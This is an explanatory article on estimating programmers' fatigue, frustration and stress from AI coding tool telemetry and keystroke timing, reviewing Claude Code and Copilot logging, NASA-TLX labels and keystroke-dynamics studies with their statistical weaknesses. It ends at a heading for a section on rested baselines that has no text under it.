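# Inferring user fatigue and frustration from interaction telemetry in AI coding tools

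## Fatigue, frustration and the data that coding tools record

AI coding tools suggest, explain and edit code at a programmer's request. They also record when the programmer enters a prompt, whether they accept or reject a suggestion, and how long they work. These records, which a program collects automatically and often sends to its maker or to an employer, are called telemetry. Researchers have proposed using telemetry to estimate whether a programmer is tired, frustrated or overloaded. The estimates are based on older work in the psychology of emotion and fatigue and in the engineering of computers that respond to their users' feelings.

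### One session and its log

Suppose that at 22:40 a programmer asks a coding agent (an assistant that carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files and running commands) to fix a failing test. The agent proposes an edit to the wrong file, and the programmer rejects it. The next proposal is no better. The programmer types a line containing a swear word, dismisses the agent's next request for permission without answering, rewords the task, and is still working on it at 00:50.

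Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents the events that an organisation can export from it. We can use the reference page for that export, *Monitoring*, to work out what data the evening would produce.

| What the programmer does | What the log can hold |
|---|---|
| Types the request | Time and length of the prompt; seconds of keyboard activity; the text itself only if someone has switched text logging on |
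| Refuses the edit | A "reject" with the source "user_reject", the tool concerned and the programming language of the file |
| Swears | Another prompt with a time and a length; the swear word only with text logging on |
| Dismisses the permission request | A "reject" with the source "user_abort" |
| Works past midnight | A timestamp on every event, under one session identifier |

Each event includes an email address if the programmer has signed in with a Claude account. The organisation has to switch this export on, and it chooses the collector that receives the data. Anthropic collects data separately. According to its *Data usage*, users who connect directly to the company's servers send it operational metrics by default, such as latency and usage patterns, but not code or file paths, and they can opt out.

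The export doesn't record the timing of individual keystrokes, which rules out keystroke dynamics, the study of when users press and release keys. An editor plug-in could supply that timing. The export also has no dedicated event for stopping the agent mid-answer, so an analyst would have to infer the stop from surrounding events, such as a new prompt seconds after an unfinished reply. The analyst would also need to know the user's time zone to tell whether they were working past midnight.

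Logged refusals can also come from settings rules or software faults. Claude Code labels decisions made by a settings rule "config", which distinguishes them from the user's own. But according to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.216 logged "user_reject" when the permission request failed. Anyone who counted refusals in those logs as a sign of irritation would have included some software faults.

### Completion, chat and agents

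Code completion tools suggest the next few words or lines while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or dismisses each suggestion. GitHub's terms for the 2021 preview of Copilot already listed suggestions that users accepted, modified and accepted, or dismissed among the data collected. Current metrics include the number of suggestions, the acceptance rate, and the numbers of lines suggested and accepted, according to *GitHub Copilot*, a guide to importing them from the monitoring company Datadog. They are available for individual users as well as whole organisations, according to GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*. Completion therefore yields many observations of one person in a short time, but each is weak evidence of mood because people often dismiss suggestions for unrelated reasons.

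Chat produces fewer events but records users' own words, which are where they are most likely to state a feeling outright. The standard counts leave those words out. Datadog lists breakdowns of Copilot chat by mode (ask, edit, plan, agent, custom), which show what kind of help people sought but not how they phrased their requests.

Fatigue and frustration are hard to infer from the logs of coding agents because the user does so little. Most of the log records the agent's activity, such as edits, lines added and deleted, commands and errors. The user's part is limited to prompts, approvals, refusals and interruptions, with long silences in which the user may be reading closely or away from the keyboard. Once a user of Claude Code allows file edits for the rest of a session, the program records later approvals as automatic. Refusals then drop towards zero, and an analyst who simply counts them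 could mistake a tired user who is approving everything for a calm one.

### Four states that can occur separately

Frustration is the unpleasant, usually agitated emotion that people feel when something blocks their progress towards a goal. In *The Confrustion Constellation*, Baker, Cloude and colleagues (2025) also treat the blocked goal as central, but they doubt that frustration is one thing. They argue for a family of related states that overlaps with confusion, which people feel when they meet information that does not fit what they know. Confusion that a learner cannot resolve can turn into frustration, and brief frustration relates to learning much as brief confusion does. The paper also cites work in which different students showed different facial expressions while frustrated. If behaviour at a keyboard varies in the same way, which seems likely, there may be no single "frustrated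 pattern" for a detector to find.

Fatigue is harder to define. *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* states that the term has no universal definition, and the definitions it collects mention long effort, prolonged stress and inadequate sleep. Here, fatigue means a reduced capacity for effort or attention after long work or too little sleep. Researchers measure mental fatigue by a decline in task performance or by people's reports of feeling tired, and *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* distinguishes between the two. These measures can disagree because people can maintain their performance for a while by trying harder. Attention also lapses in rested people during dull tasks, which some researchers attribute to boredom, according to *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*.

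Stress is a state of strain that arises when a person faces demands that seem to exceed their ability to cope. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's limited working memory, not a feeling. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) report in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "mental workload", for which one review counted 68 definitions.

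Frustration, fatigue, stress and heavy load on working memory can each occur without the others. A programmer who slept well and finds the build server broken for the fourth time that week is frustrated but not tired. Another, working at one in the morning with every test passing, may be content but so tired that they have to read a single line three times. A release date can cause stress even when the work is going smoothly. Tracing a bug through six functions loads working memory heavily, but many programmers enjoy it. In the session above, the swear word is fair evidence of frustration but poor evidence of fatigue. The 00:50 timestamp suggests fatigue more than frustration, although the programmer may have got up at noon.

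Psychologists often place feelings on two axes. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is; arousal is how calm or agitated the person is. In the circumplex model, which Russell and colleagues proposed, feelings shade into one another around a circle on the plane of these two axes. Baker and colleagues put frustration at strongly negative valence and above-medium arousal. Tiredness is unpleasant too, but it belongs at the low end of arousal, where a study of yoga for cancer survivors, *Affect and Mindfulness as Predictors of Change in Mood Disturbance*, places it. A detector that responds only to displeasure will therefore mix up the tired and the frustrated, and one that responds only to arousal will mix up the furious and the elated. Stress and confusion lie in the same corner as frustration, so even both axes together separate those three badly. (EU law also distinguishes tiredness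 from emotion, for its own reasons.)

### Self-reports as labels

To learn which behaviour goes with which state, a researcher needs a record of the state. This record, called the label, is usually the person's own report.

The best-known questionnaire for the purpose is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Sandra Hart developed it in the 1980s at the agency's Ames Research Center, as NASA records, and its first use was with pilots. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, which NASA sets out in its manual, the person also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight *w*, from 0 to 5, and with ratings *r* the overall score is

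(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

The programmer might rate the evening 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 40 for time pressure, 60 for performance (on a scale from good to poor), 65 for effort and 85 for frustration, with respective weights of 4, 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The overall score is then 1,015 / 15, or about 68. The unweighted average, which Babaei and colleagues say is now the recommended version, is about 54. Neither number shows that frustration was the highest rating, so researchers who want a label for frustration should use the frustration rating rather than the overall score.

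The NASA-TLX frustration scale covers how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the person felt, so its ratings can't be used to distinguish stress from frustration. The designers had found separate ratings of the two redundant. They also dropped fatigue, which an earlier nine-scale version had included, because it proved irrelevant to workload. A high NASA-TLX score therefore can't serve as a label for fatigue, and a fatigue study needs its own question or a measured fall in performance.

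Researchers disagree about how far to trust the ratings. NASA reports that in two simulator studies, one of them with helicopters, ratings people gave while watching a replay correlated highly with those they had given at the time. If this also holds for programming, a researcher could replay a coding session and collect ratings afterwards instead of interrupting it. But when Babaei and colleagues tested NASA-TLX and a rival questionnaire on a typical computer task, they found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either detected the differences that interface designers care about. They also cite evidence that ratings follow workload along an S-shaped curve, so a rating of 80 does not mean a third more load than a rating of 60.

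Coding tools also collect self-reports. Claude Code sometimes displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and an organisation can export the answers along with the other events. These answers are not reliable labels for the user's own state, because the question is about the assistant and an exhausted user can still be very pleased with it.

### From log to use

The founding text on computers that respond to such states is Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997), which defined the field as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Her examples include users who repeatedly click on something that does not work, as if the machine would notice their frustration, and an imagined piano tutor that slows down when a learner is frustrated and making mistakes. The tutor would read the learner's face, posture and perhaps heart rate, whereas a coding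 tool ordinarily has data only on the user's actions. In a retrospective, Picard (2010) recalled that the idea of affective computing had once seemed ludicrous.

Every method since then, whether it uses typing rhythm or the wording of prompts, follows the same chain: event log, features, label, detector, estimate, use. Features are numbers that a program computes from a stretch of the log. For the evening session, they might be the share of proposals refused in the last twenty minutes, the average prompt length and the hours since the last long break. For typing, they are mainly dwell time (how long a key stays down) and flight time (the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next). The label might be a frustration rating of 85 at 23:15. The detector is a rule or statistical model that researchers fit to many such pairs of features and labels and then test, preferably on people whose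 data was not used in the fitting (a person-independent test). For a new session, it produces an estimate, such as a 70% chance that the user would report frustration. Somebody then has to decide whether to use the estimate to shorten an answer, offer help or add a line to a manager's dashboard, or to do nothing with it.

The estimate predicts the label, so if the label came from a questionnaire that blends stress with frustration, the estimate blends them too, however good the model is. The setting in which researchers collected the labels also matters, because annoyance that an experimenter provokes for ten minutes may not resemble the kind that builds up over two hours with an agent. Yang and Qin (2021), in *A Review of Emotion Recognition Methods from Keystroke, Mouse, and Touchscreen Dynamics*, start their list of questions with the methods that studies use to elicit emotions, before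 features and classifiers.

Later analysis cannot recover details that a coding tool never recorded. *CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a VS Code plug-in that logs eight types of event with millisecond timestamps: opening and leaving a file, insertions, deletions, copying, pasting, and switching away from the editor and back. To reduce noise, the plug-in records only insertions longer than three characters, but it records even single-character deletions. Researchers could therefore use the log to study bursts of deletion, but not typing rhythm. In 150 trials with two users, the plug-in recorded insertions and deletions without error. Basha and colleagues suggest that the data could trigger hints when a user appears to be struggling, but the trials tested only the recording of events. Testing whether those events reveal struggle would require labels showing when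 users were struggling.

A frustration detector's sensitivity is the share of frustrated moments that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other moments that it leaves unflagged. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct. The base rate is the share of all moments in which the person is frustrated. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, treat sensitivity and specificity as largely stable properties of a test, whereas positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer. If a detector does well on laboratory sessions designed to annoy people, a larger share of its alarms will therefore be false in ordinary work, where frustration is less common.

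## Inferring stress and frustration from typing rhythm

A keyboard logger records the time of each key press and release in milliseconds. Security researchers use these timings to check who is typing, because people's rhythms differ. Using them to estimate how the person feels is a newer idea. In *The Influence of Emotion on Keyboard Typing*, Lee, Tsui and Hsiao (2015) trace it to an experiment that researchers proposed in 2003 but did not carry out themselves, and they date the first series of detectors from 2009. Published accuracies since then range from no better than chance to 94%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers designed the experiments and processed the data.

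### From key events to features

Most keystroke detectors start from two timings and one count:

- dwell time = release of a key − press of the same key
- flight time = press of the next key − release of this key
- correction rate = number of backspaces / number of keystrokes

If a programmer types the word "let", the log might hold these times:

| Key | Pressed at | Released at | Dwell time | Flight time to next key |
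|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0 ms | 95 ms | 95 ms | 140 ms |
| e | 235 ms | 320 ms | 85 ms | −20 ms |
| t | 300 ms | 390 ms | 90 ms | |

The negative flight time is valid because the programmer pressed "t" before releasing "e", as fast typists often do. Maalej, Kallel and Sanchez Medina (2022) warn in *Investigating Keystroke Dynamics and their Relevance for Real-time Emotion Recognition* that a program has to allow for this.

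Researchers also time pairs and triplets of keys, which they call digraphs and trigraphs. *Keystroke Dynamics Patterns While Writing Positive and Negative Opinions* (Kołakowska and Landowska, 2021) computed 51 features from students' typing as they wrote opinions: averages and standard deviations of the timings within digraphs and trigraphs, keystrokes per second, and how often the students used the space bar, shift, arrow and deletion keys. The study's logger recorded that a letter key was pressed but not which letter, so a tool could collect typing rhythm without collecting the text.

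The correction rate is simple to compute but easy to distort. Fourteen backspaces in 200 keystrokes give a rate of 0.07. If the programmer instead deletes a whole word with one shortcut, or undoes a paste, the rate drops even though the number of mistakes hasn't changed. Code completion also removes many of the keystrokes in which mistakes would have occurred.

### The personal z-score

A flight time of 185 ms means little until we know whose it is. A practised typist might reach that only when something is wrong, while a two-finger typist might never get so fast. Detectors therefore often compare people with themselves, using the z-score:

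*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the average in the current window (a stretch of typing), *μ* is the person's usual average, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much window averages usually vary. If the programmer's usual flight time is 140 ms with a standard deviation of 30 ms, and the current window averages 185 ms, then *z* = (185 − 140) / 30 = 1.5.

The standard deviation has to describe window averages, not single keystrokes. If keystrokes vary independently, an average over 100 of them varies a tenth as much as a single one, so using the standard deviation of single keystrokes would make the score ten times too small.

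If the programmer's scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of windows will score above 1.5 during ordinary work. Someone who fills 60 windows a day would therefore exceed 1.5 about four times on a day when nothing went wrong.

Frustration could produce the 185 ms window. So could any of these:

- The programmer is typing brackets, underscores and unfamiliar names instead of plain words.
- They have moved from a desktop keyboard to a laptop. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) lists keyboard hardware and surroundings, along with fatigue, among the things that still degrade systems for identifying typists.
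- They are tired. On smartphones, typing speed varies with the number of hours people have been awake, according to *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*.
- They are reading an error message as they type, or someone is talking to them.
- A wrist hurts, or one hand is holding a cup.
- They are thinking hard about the problem and enjoying it.
- They are under stress from a deadline, but nothing is blocking their progress.

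A frustrated person may also type faster. Kołakowska and Landowska describe one earlier study in which typing slowed with negative emotions and another in which confusion and frustration went with fast, careless writing. A score of −1.5 could therefore be as good a sign of frustration as +1.5, and a detector with a single threshold for slow typing would miss frustrated users who speed up.

### Windows, features and the classifier

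Before computing averages, a program has to divide the stream of events into windows, which can have a fixed duration. Marrone and Sansone, in *Identifying Users’ Emotional States through Keystroke Dynamics*, used 15-second windows and classified 76% of cases correctly, compared with 80% for a rival method that used whole typing sessions averaging 84 seconds. Short windows allow a quick response, but each contains few keystrokes, so one long hesitation can dominate the average.

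Kołakowska and Landowska instead started a new sequence whenever three seconds passed without a key press, which kept the time a student spent staring at the screen out of the flight times. For a programmer, that rule would discard some of the most interesting behaviour, since a stuck person may type a few characters, stop for ten seconds, and delete them. An analyst could keep the number and length of pauses as separate features.

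The next step is to decide which of the 51 features to keep. About two or three would differ between any two sets of texts at the usual 5% significance level by chance alone. In the opinion study, 12 differed between positive and negative opinions. After Kołakowska and Landowska applied a standard correction for testing so many features at once, only how often students pressed the space bar still differed significantly. This is weak evidence for a theory of how displeasure affects typing.

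A classifier then learns to assign windows to categories such as "stressed" and "not stressed". The nearest-neighbour method does this by comparing each new window with labelled training windows. Suppose a new window has z-scores of 1.5 for flight time, 0.2 for dwell time and 1.0 for correction rate. The program finds the three training windows with the closest scores. If people were stressed in two of the three, it labels the new window "stressed". A decision tree instead applies a series of thresholds, such as "flight time above 1.2, then correction rate above 0.8", and a random forest combines the results of many such trees. A support vector machine, which performed best in the opinion study, finds the boundary with the widest gap between two categories.

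Researchers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the labelled data into five or ten parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The test is person-independent only if they keep all of a person's typing in the same part. Some also shuffle the labels and retrain many times to see how often meaningless labels produce an equally good score.

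### Fixed text and free text

In fixed-text experiments, everyone copies the same characters, so differences in timing can't come from the wording or from pauses to compose a sentence. In *The Effect of Socially Evaluated Multitasking Stress on Typing Rhythms*, for example, 116 people typed a six-word phrase 80 times before and after 15 minutes of stressful multitasking. Lee and colleagues used a single sequence of digits partly because, in their pilot experiments, the relation between emotion and timing seemed to change with the keys and their order.

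In free text, people write what they like, which is closer to real use, but the keystroke timings then reflect thinking as well as finger movement. Maalej and colleagues note that fixed text has tended to give better results.

Coding tools get almost nothing but free text, and code is an awkward kind because it is full of symbols and invented names. Timing only recurring sequences is a partial remedy. Kołakowska and Landowska describe an earlier study that used the 20 most frequent digraphs and the 20 most frequent trigraphs that form whole words in Polish. A coding tool could do the same with "if" or "return", but these are also the words that a completion tool is most likely to finish for the programmer.

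### Six experiments

Vizer, Zhou and Sears (2009) described the earliest of the much-cited detectors in *Automated stress detection using keystroke and linguistic features*. Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) followed with a field study of 15 emotional states, collecting self-reports in daily life. The results least favourable to detecting stress from typing are in *Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?*, which combines a laboratory experiment with a much larger online one. The table lists them with the three studies already mentioned.

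| Study | People | What they typed | Where the label came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vizer and colleagues | 24 | Made-up emails | The condition: mental stress, physical stress or neither | 75% correct for mental stress against neutral, 62.5% for physical stress |
| Epp and colleagues | 12 | A fixed text, plus everyday typing | Self-reports | 77–88% for the best six states |
| Lee and colleagues | 52, of whom 41 analysed | "748596132" after each of 63 sounds | Self-ratings after each sound | Average shifts of 2 to 5 ms; no detector |
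| *Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?* | 53 in the laboratory, 924 online | Strings of six characters | The condition: high or low stress | No better than chance |
| Kołakowska and Landowska | 49 | Opinions on their best and worst teachers and subjects | The kind of opinion requested | About 63% |
| Maalej and colleagues (EmoSurv) | 88 | Fixed and free text | The video just shown | 30–38% on raw timings, up to 94% after processing |

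The percentages are not directly comparable. Vizer and colleagues distinguished between two conditions at a time, Epp and colleagues built a yes-or-no detector for each state, and Maalej and colleagues chose among several emotions at once, which is harder. Even so, a real effect of stress on typing ought to show up more consistently than this.

### Composing and copying

Vizer and colleagues analysed text that people composed as they typed. Their 42 features covered both keystrokes and language, including the number of backspaces and the number of different words. Their 75% result therefore reflects rhythm and wording together. Someone under mental strain might choose simpler words or stop more often to think, and a classifier could detect that even if their finger movements didn't change.

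*Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?* tested typing in a laboratory task that required copying but no composition. Participants first did mental arithmetic. In the high-stress condition, the experimenters called it a monitored performance test and set hard sums against a ticking clock; in the low-stress condition, they called it an exercise and set easier sums. Participants then copied seven strings of six digits. Average typing latency was 589 ms under high stress and 570 ms under low stress. Of the 11 features tested, only latency differed significantly after correction for multiple tests, and it narrowly met the threshold.

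That difference did not recur in the online experiment, where again only one measure changed, this time the variability of dwell times. Nearest-neighbour classifiers did not beat chance in either experiment, even when they used each person's change from a comparison condition instead of the raw values.

These results fit the idea that mental stress affects composing more than copying. But they do not establish it, because the experiments also differed in the amount of typing (42 correct digits is very little) and in the severity of the stress. The laboratory participants also had to type with only their right hand because the left had electrodes on it. Selective publication may have widened the gap between the results for composing and copying. According to the Hogrefe paper, Vizer and colleagues had people write both standardised and free texts but published only the results for free text.

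### Labels and what people felt

In the online stress experiment, participants in the high-stress condition reported only slightly more stress, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. It is therefore not surprising that their typing hardly changed. The null result is evidence against detecting mild stress from a few copied strings, but it is weaker evidence against detecting frustration in a programmer who has spent three hours trying to fix a broken build.

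The opinion study has a similar weakness, because its "negative" label described what students wrote better than how they felt. Students rated their pleasure on a nine-point scale on which 1 was the most pleasant. The average was 3.24 after they wrote positive opinions and 4.14 after they described their worst teachers and subjects, which is still on the pleasant side of the scale. Lee and colleagues were more careful and recorded ratings after every sound, but their sounds produced at most annoyance or alarm, not anger.

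Maalej and colleagues avoided self-reports because, they argued, people may misjudge or disguise their own emotions, whereas videos from earlier research are known to induce particular ones. They labelled anyone who typed after a clip of domestic violence "angry" and anyone who typed after a film of a weeping child "sad". A multiple-choice question checked that people had watched the clip, but not what they felt, and some viewers of domestic violence are surely more frightened or sad than angry. The order of the tasks is also a problem. *EmoSurv*, by Maalej and Kallel, reports that participants gave their neutral sample first, before they had any practice with the task.

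Epp and colleagues collected the most natural labels, because people reported states that arose in their own work. Their design is the closest of the six to what a coding tool would do, but it had only 12 participants and could only study feelings that happened to occur.

### Small shifts and large differences between people

The experiment by Lee and colleagues gives the clearest idea of the signal's size. Dwell time averaged 108.8 ms when people rated themselves calm and 106.7 ms when they felt highly aroused. Flight time was longest at medium arousal (108.0 ms), compared with 103.3 ms at low and 104.3 ms at high. Neither timing differed significantly with how pleasant the feeling was, which matters because unpleasantness is part of what separates frustration from excitement.

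Flight time varied far more between people than between these averages, with a standard deviation of almost 40 ms. With practice, the average flight time fell from 216 to 125 ms during a 40-second warm-up, a drop nearly twenty times the largest difference associated with emotion. For the programmer with a standard deviation of 30 ms, a 5 ms shift would give a z-score of about 0.17, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

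The effect on flight time also depended on who was in the analysis. Lee and colleagues had excluded 11 people whose ratings hardly changed from sound to sound. When they included these people and filled in the missing values with averages, the effect on flight time disappeared, but the effect on dwell time remained.

Averaging over many people can make a small effect visible. In *How you type is what you type*, López-Carral, Santos-Pata and colleagues (2019) asked 400 people to caption 46 images that other people had already rated for emotional content, then averaged all participants' typing for each image. The more pleasant the image, the shorter the dwell time (a correlation of −0.29), and the more arousing the image, the shorter the flight time (−0.38). When they grouped the images into a few broad bins, the correlations became a perfect −1.0, which only means that the averages fell steadily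 from bin to bin. These correlations describe group averages for each image or bin. In a single caption from one person, the differences between typists would no longer be averaged out.

Personal baselines address this, and Lee and colleagues recommended personal models for that reason. In the opinion study, a classifier trained on unadjusted features classified 109 of 196 texts correctly, where guessing would average 98. After Kołakowska and Landowska subtracted each student's own baseline, it classified 123 correctly. The gain is real but probably overstated, because they calculated the baseline from the whole session, including the texts being classified. A live tool would have to calculate it from typing on earlier days, when the programmer may have been using another keyboard or writing another language.

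### Choosing which result to report

Epp and colleagues trained detectors for 15 states and highlighted the best ones, which were for confidence, hesitance, nervousness, relaxation, sadness and tiredness. They also described the detectors for anger and excitement, at 84%, as promising. Frustration and stress were among the 15 states but not among these eight. Lee and colleagues give the average for all 15 as 75%, so the seven remaining detectors, including those for frustration and stress, must have averaged less than that. The 88% figure is for a different state and does not support claims about detecting frustration.

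Overall accuracy can also hide failure on the cases that matter. Kołakowska and Landowska trained a second classifier on the students' own pleasure ratings. One version classified 76% of the texts correctly but found only 6 of the 28 whose writers reported low pleasure. The other 168 texts were in the "high" category, so always answering "high" would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers call the result for the low-pleasure class unacceptable.

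The 94% for EmoSurv needs the most explanation. On raw timings, the best algorithm for fixed text was right 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When Maalej and colleagues standardised the timings with z-scores, accuracy rose to 76%. They took this as proof that a detector must allow for differences between typists.

However, their z-score differs from the personal one described above because it uses the mean and standard deviation of one person's typing in one task, where a task is the text that the person typed in one emotional state. Standardising in this way sets everyone's average to zero in every state, which erases any general slowing or speeding that anger might cause. That seems unlikely to help a classifier recognise anger. The classifier may instead have learned to recognise individual recordings, since the data had one row per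 keystroke and the cross-validation probably put rows from the same recording in both training and test sets. A live tool also could not use this procedure, because the procedure requires knowing when each emotional state begins and ends.

The last increase in accuracy, from 76% to 94%, came from resampling. The program drew rows at random and put each back before the next draw, so some rows appeared several times and others not at all. Maalej and colleagues divided the data for cross-validation only after this resampling. If the new dataset was as large as the old one, about 59% of the rows in each test had an exact copy in the training data. A classifier that got every copy right, and 76% of the rest, would score about 90% without having learned anything new about emotion. The four algorithms scored between 84% and 94% on fixed text. The 94% should therefore not serve as an estimate of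 how well typing reveals feelings, and neither should the 76%, given the doubts about the z-scores.

### Office studies and newer models

More realistic experiments have produced moderate results. Researchers at ETH Zurich recorded 90 people doing simulated office work, such as planning appointments, and regularly asked them how stressed they felt, according to The Star's *Swiss researchers use typing, mouse clicks to detect office stress* (2023). They combined mouse and keyboard features in a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* reports F1 scores of 0.625 for perceived stress, 0.631 for arousal and 0.775 for valence. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. Typing and mouse movements did better than heart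 rate variability, a more established measure of stress, but the scores don't show how well typing would do alone.

Evidence from real offices is more limited. *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies* describes two pilots, with 38 and 19 workers, that ran for two to five months. It notes that earlier work had relied on laboratories or on very uniform tasks such as student exams. Some of the Zurich researchers then ran a field study, *One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025), which followed 36 office employees for eight weeks and collected mouse, keyboard and heart data along with self-reported stress. The paper describes previous findings on mouse and keyboard data as mixed and raises concerns about the robustness and validity of existing methods for detecting stress.

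Recent work on mental health shows the same inconsistency for other states. In the studies that *Tapping into truth* reviews, people with more depressive symptoms typed more slowly in some samples and faster in another, where the association was weak. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, a scoping review, includes a study in which psychological distress correlated with flight time at only −0.07. The correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests but accounts for about half a percent of the variation. The same review found three studies whose models combined several keystroke features and separated groups far better. However, depression lasts for weeks, so a model can average over much more typing than a coding tool would have for a bout of frustration.

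Deep neural networks, which learn features from raw key events, have mainly advanced the identification of typists. *Impact of Data Breadth and Depth on Performance of Siamese Neural Network* (2025) attributes slow early progress even on that task to small datasets, a limit that eased in 2018 when a large dataset from Aalto University was released. *LSTM-based ensemble models for keystroke dynamics authentication* applies networks designed for sequences to the same task.

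Identifying a typist is easier for such models than detecting emotion. The researchers know who typed each sample, so the label is certain, and it stays the same all day. Identification also relies on the large differences between people that obscure an emotional effect of 5 ms. A network trained to detect frustration could use these differences too, by learning which participants tended to report frustration instead of how frustration changes their typing.

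An editor plug-in that logged every key press could collect months of one programmer's typing, which would give a far better personal baseline than a 15-minute laboratory session. Labels for how the programmer felt would still be scarce, because someone would have to ask often enough to catch the frustrated moments, and each question would interrupt the programmer again.

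## Inferring fatigue from typing speed, errors and working hours

Frustration can come and go within minutes, so a detector can look for it in a short stretch of typing. Fatigue usually builds over hours and also depends on sleep and the time of day, and people can hide it for a while by trying harder. A detector therefore has to compare someone's current typing with their typing when rested, using records from many days.

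Three claims about typing and fatigue are easy to confuse. The first is that tired people type differently on average, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of people. The second is that typing can reveal whether a particular person is tired now, and the most direct test of this had 14 participants. The third and strongest is that an alarm from a fatigue detector predicts worse code, which the studies of tired programmers described below did not test.

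### Sleep, time of day and average typing speed

*Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of the average effect, combined the Bing searches of 31,793 people with sleep records from their Microsoft wristbands. Bing's search box sends requests to the server as people type, to suggest completions. The time between consecutive requests gave the time per keystroke, which averaged 225 ms.

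Most people get up at about the same time every day, so the effects of time of day and hours awake are hard to separate. Althoff and colleagues fitted a model that treats each keystroke time as a sum:

keystroke time = constant + key typed + time of day + hours awake + last night's sleep + error

With 69 million keystrokes, including many at unusual hours, they could estimate each term.

| Factor | Gap between fastest and slowest | When typing was slowest |
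|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 40 ms (18%) | Around 04:00 to 06:00 |
| Hours awake | 42 ms (19%) | At about 16 hours, where the analysis stopped |
| Time in bed the night before | 12 ms (5%) | After nights much shorter or longer than 7 to 7.5 hours |

People also typed slowly in the first two hours after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. If a detector used the first typing of the day as its "rested" baseline, the baseline would be too slow.

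People typed 4.8% slower after two nights in a row with less than six hours in bed than after two longer nights. Their speed took six days to return to normal, partly because people who had two short nights tended to have more of them that week. People who went to bed at least an hour later than usual typed 7.3% slower the next day, even when they spent seven to eight hours in bed.

For someone who averages 225 ms, a 4.8% slowdown is about 11 ms. Ordinary variation over a day is almost four times as large. A tool that compared this morning's typing with last night's could easily miss the effect of two nights of bad sleep, or detect an effect that wasn't there.

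The newest large study, *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, followed 366 trainee doctors in the United States, who often work long and irregular hours, and used 45,042 half-hour records of their phone typing. After adjustment for time of day and other factors, typing speed peaked about 7.5 hours after waking, at 0.098 standard deviations above the person's own average. By 15.3 hours, it had fallen to just over 0.1 standard deviations below that average. In laboratory studies, people start to miss more signals in a reaction-time test at a similar point, after 15.8 hours awake.

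The timing agrees well with sleep research, but the effect is small. If the z-scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1 at both times, a record taken after 15.3 hours awake would be slower than one taken at the best time of day in only 56% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Even at the doctors' best time, more than 40% of records were over 0.1 standard deviations slower than the person's average. The researchers suggest that context explains some of this, since a message to a friend takes less thought than an email about work.

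### Slowing down during office work

Neither study measured how long people had been working. *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting* (de Jong, Jolij and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which 24 younger and 24 middle-aged people did typing and mouse tasks for two hours. Both groups reported more fatigue by the end, and both typed more slowly over time. Because participants rated their own fatigue, this is more direct evidence of a link between fatigue and typing than hours awake can provide.

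Some of the same researchers then tried the method in real offices. De Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*, installed a keylogger on the computers of 45 university employees for six weeks. It recorded when each key was pressed, but not which key it was, except for backspace. Every minute, the program calculated the average interval between key presses and the share of key presses that were backspaces over the previous 15 minutes, leaving out pauses of more than five seconds. The analysis used only blocks with at least 45 minutes of these averages. Just 22 employees produced enough blocks, because the others taught, collected data or moved between computers.

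In the morning, typing speed stayed roughly constant over two hours of continuous work, but the share of backspaces rose by 1.6 percentage points from about 8%. In the afternoon, backspaces rose by the same amount, and the interval between key presses also grew by 11.5 ms, or about 4%. The researchers interpret this to mean that people at first kept up their speed but made more mistakes, and later could maintain neither speed nor accuracy. If so, a detector that measured only speed would miss the morning fatigue.

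Corrections are a less reliable sign of fatigue elsewhere. The trainee doctors' deletion rate hardly changed with hours awake, perhaps because phones correct mistakes automatically and people also delete text to improve it. Programmers, too, often delete working code for good reasons.

The office study has several weaknesses as evidence about fatigue:

- Nobody measured the employees' fatigue during the day. The researchers inferred it from the time of day and the length of the typing block.
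- The employees received feedback on their typing by text message every working day, so they may have changed how they worked.
- Successive 15-minute averages share 14 of their 15 minutes. The statistical tests nevertheless had more than 90,000 degrees of freedom, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.
- The pattern varied by day. On Monday afternoons and Friday mornings, people typed faster as they went on. Fridays had the fastest typing of the week, which is hard to explain by accumulated fatigue.

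These averages would probably not surprise a sleep researcher, but they do not show how well a tool could judge one employee's fatigue on a given afternoon.

### Building a rested baseline

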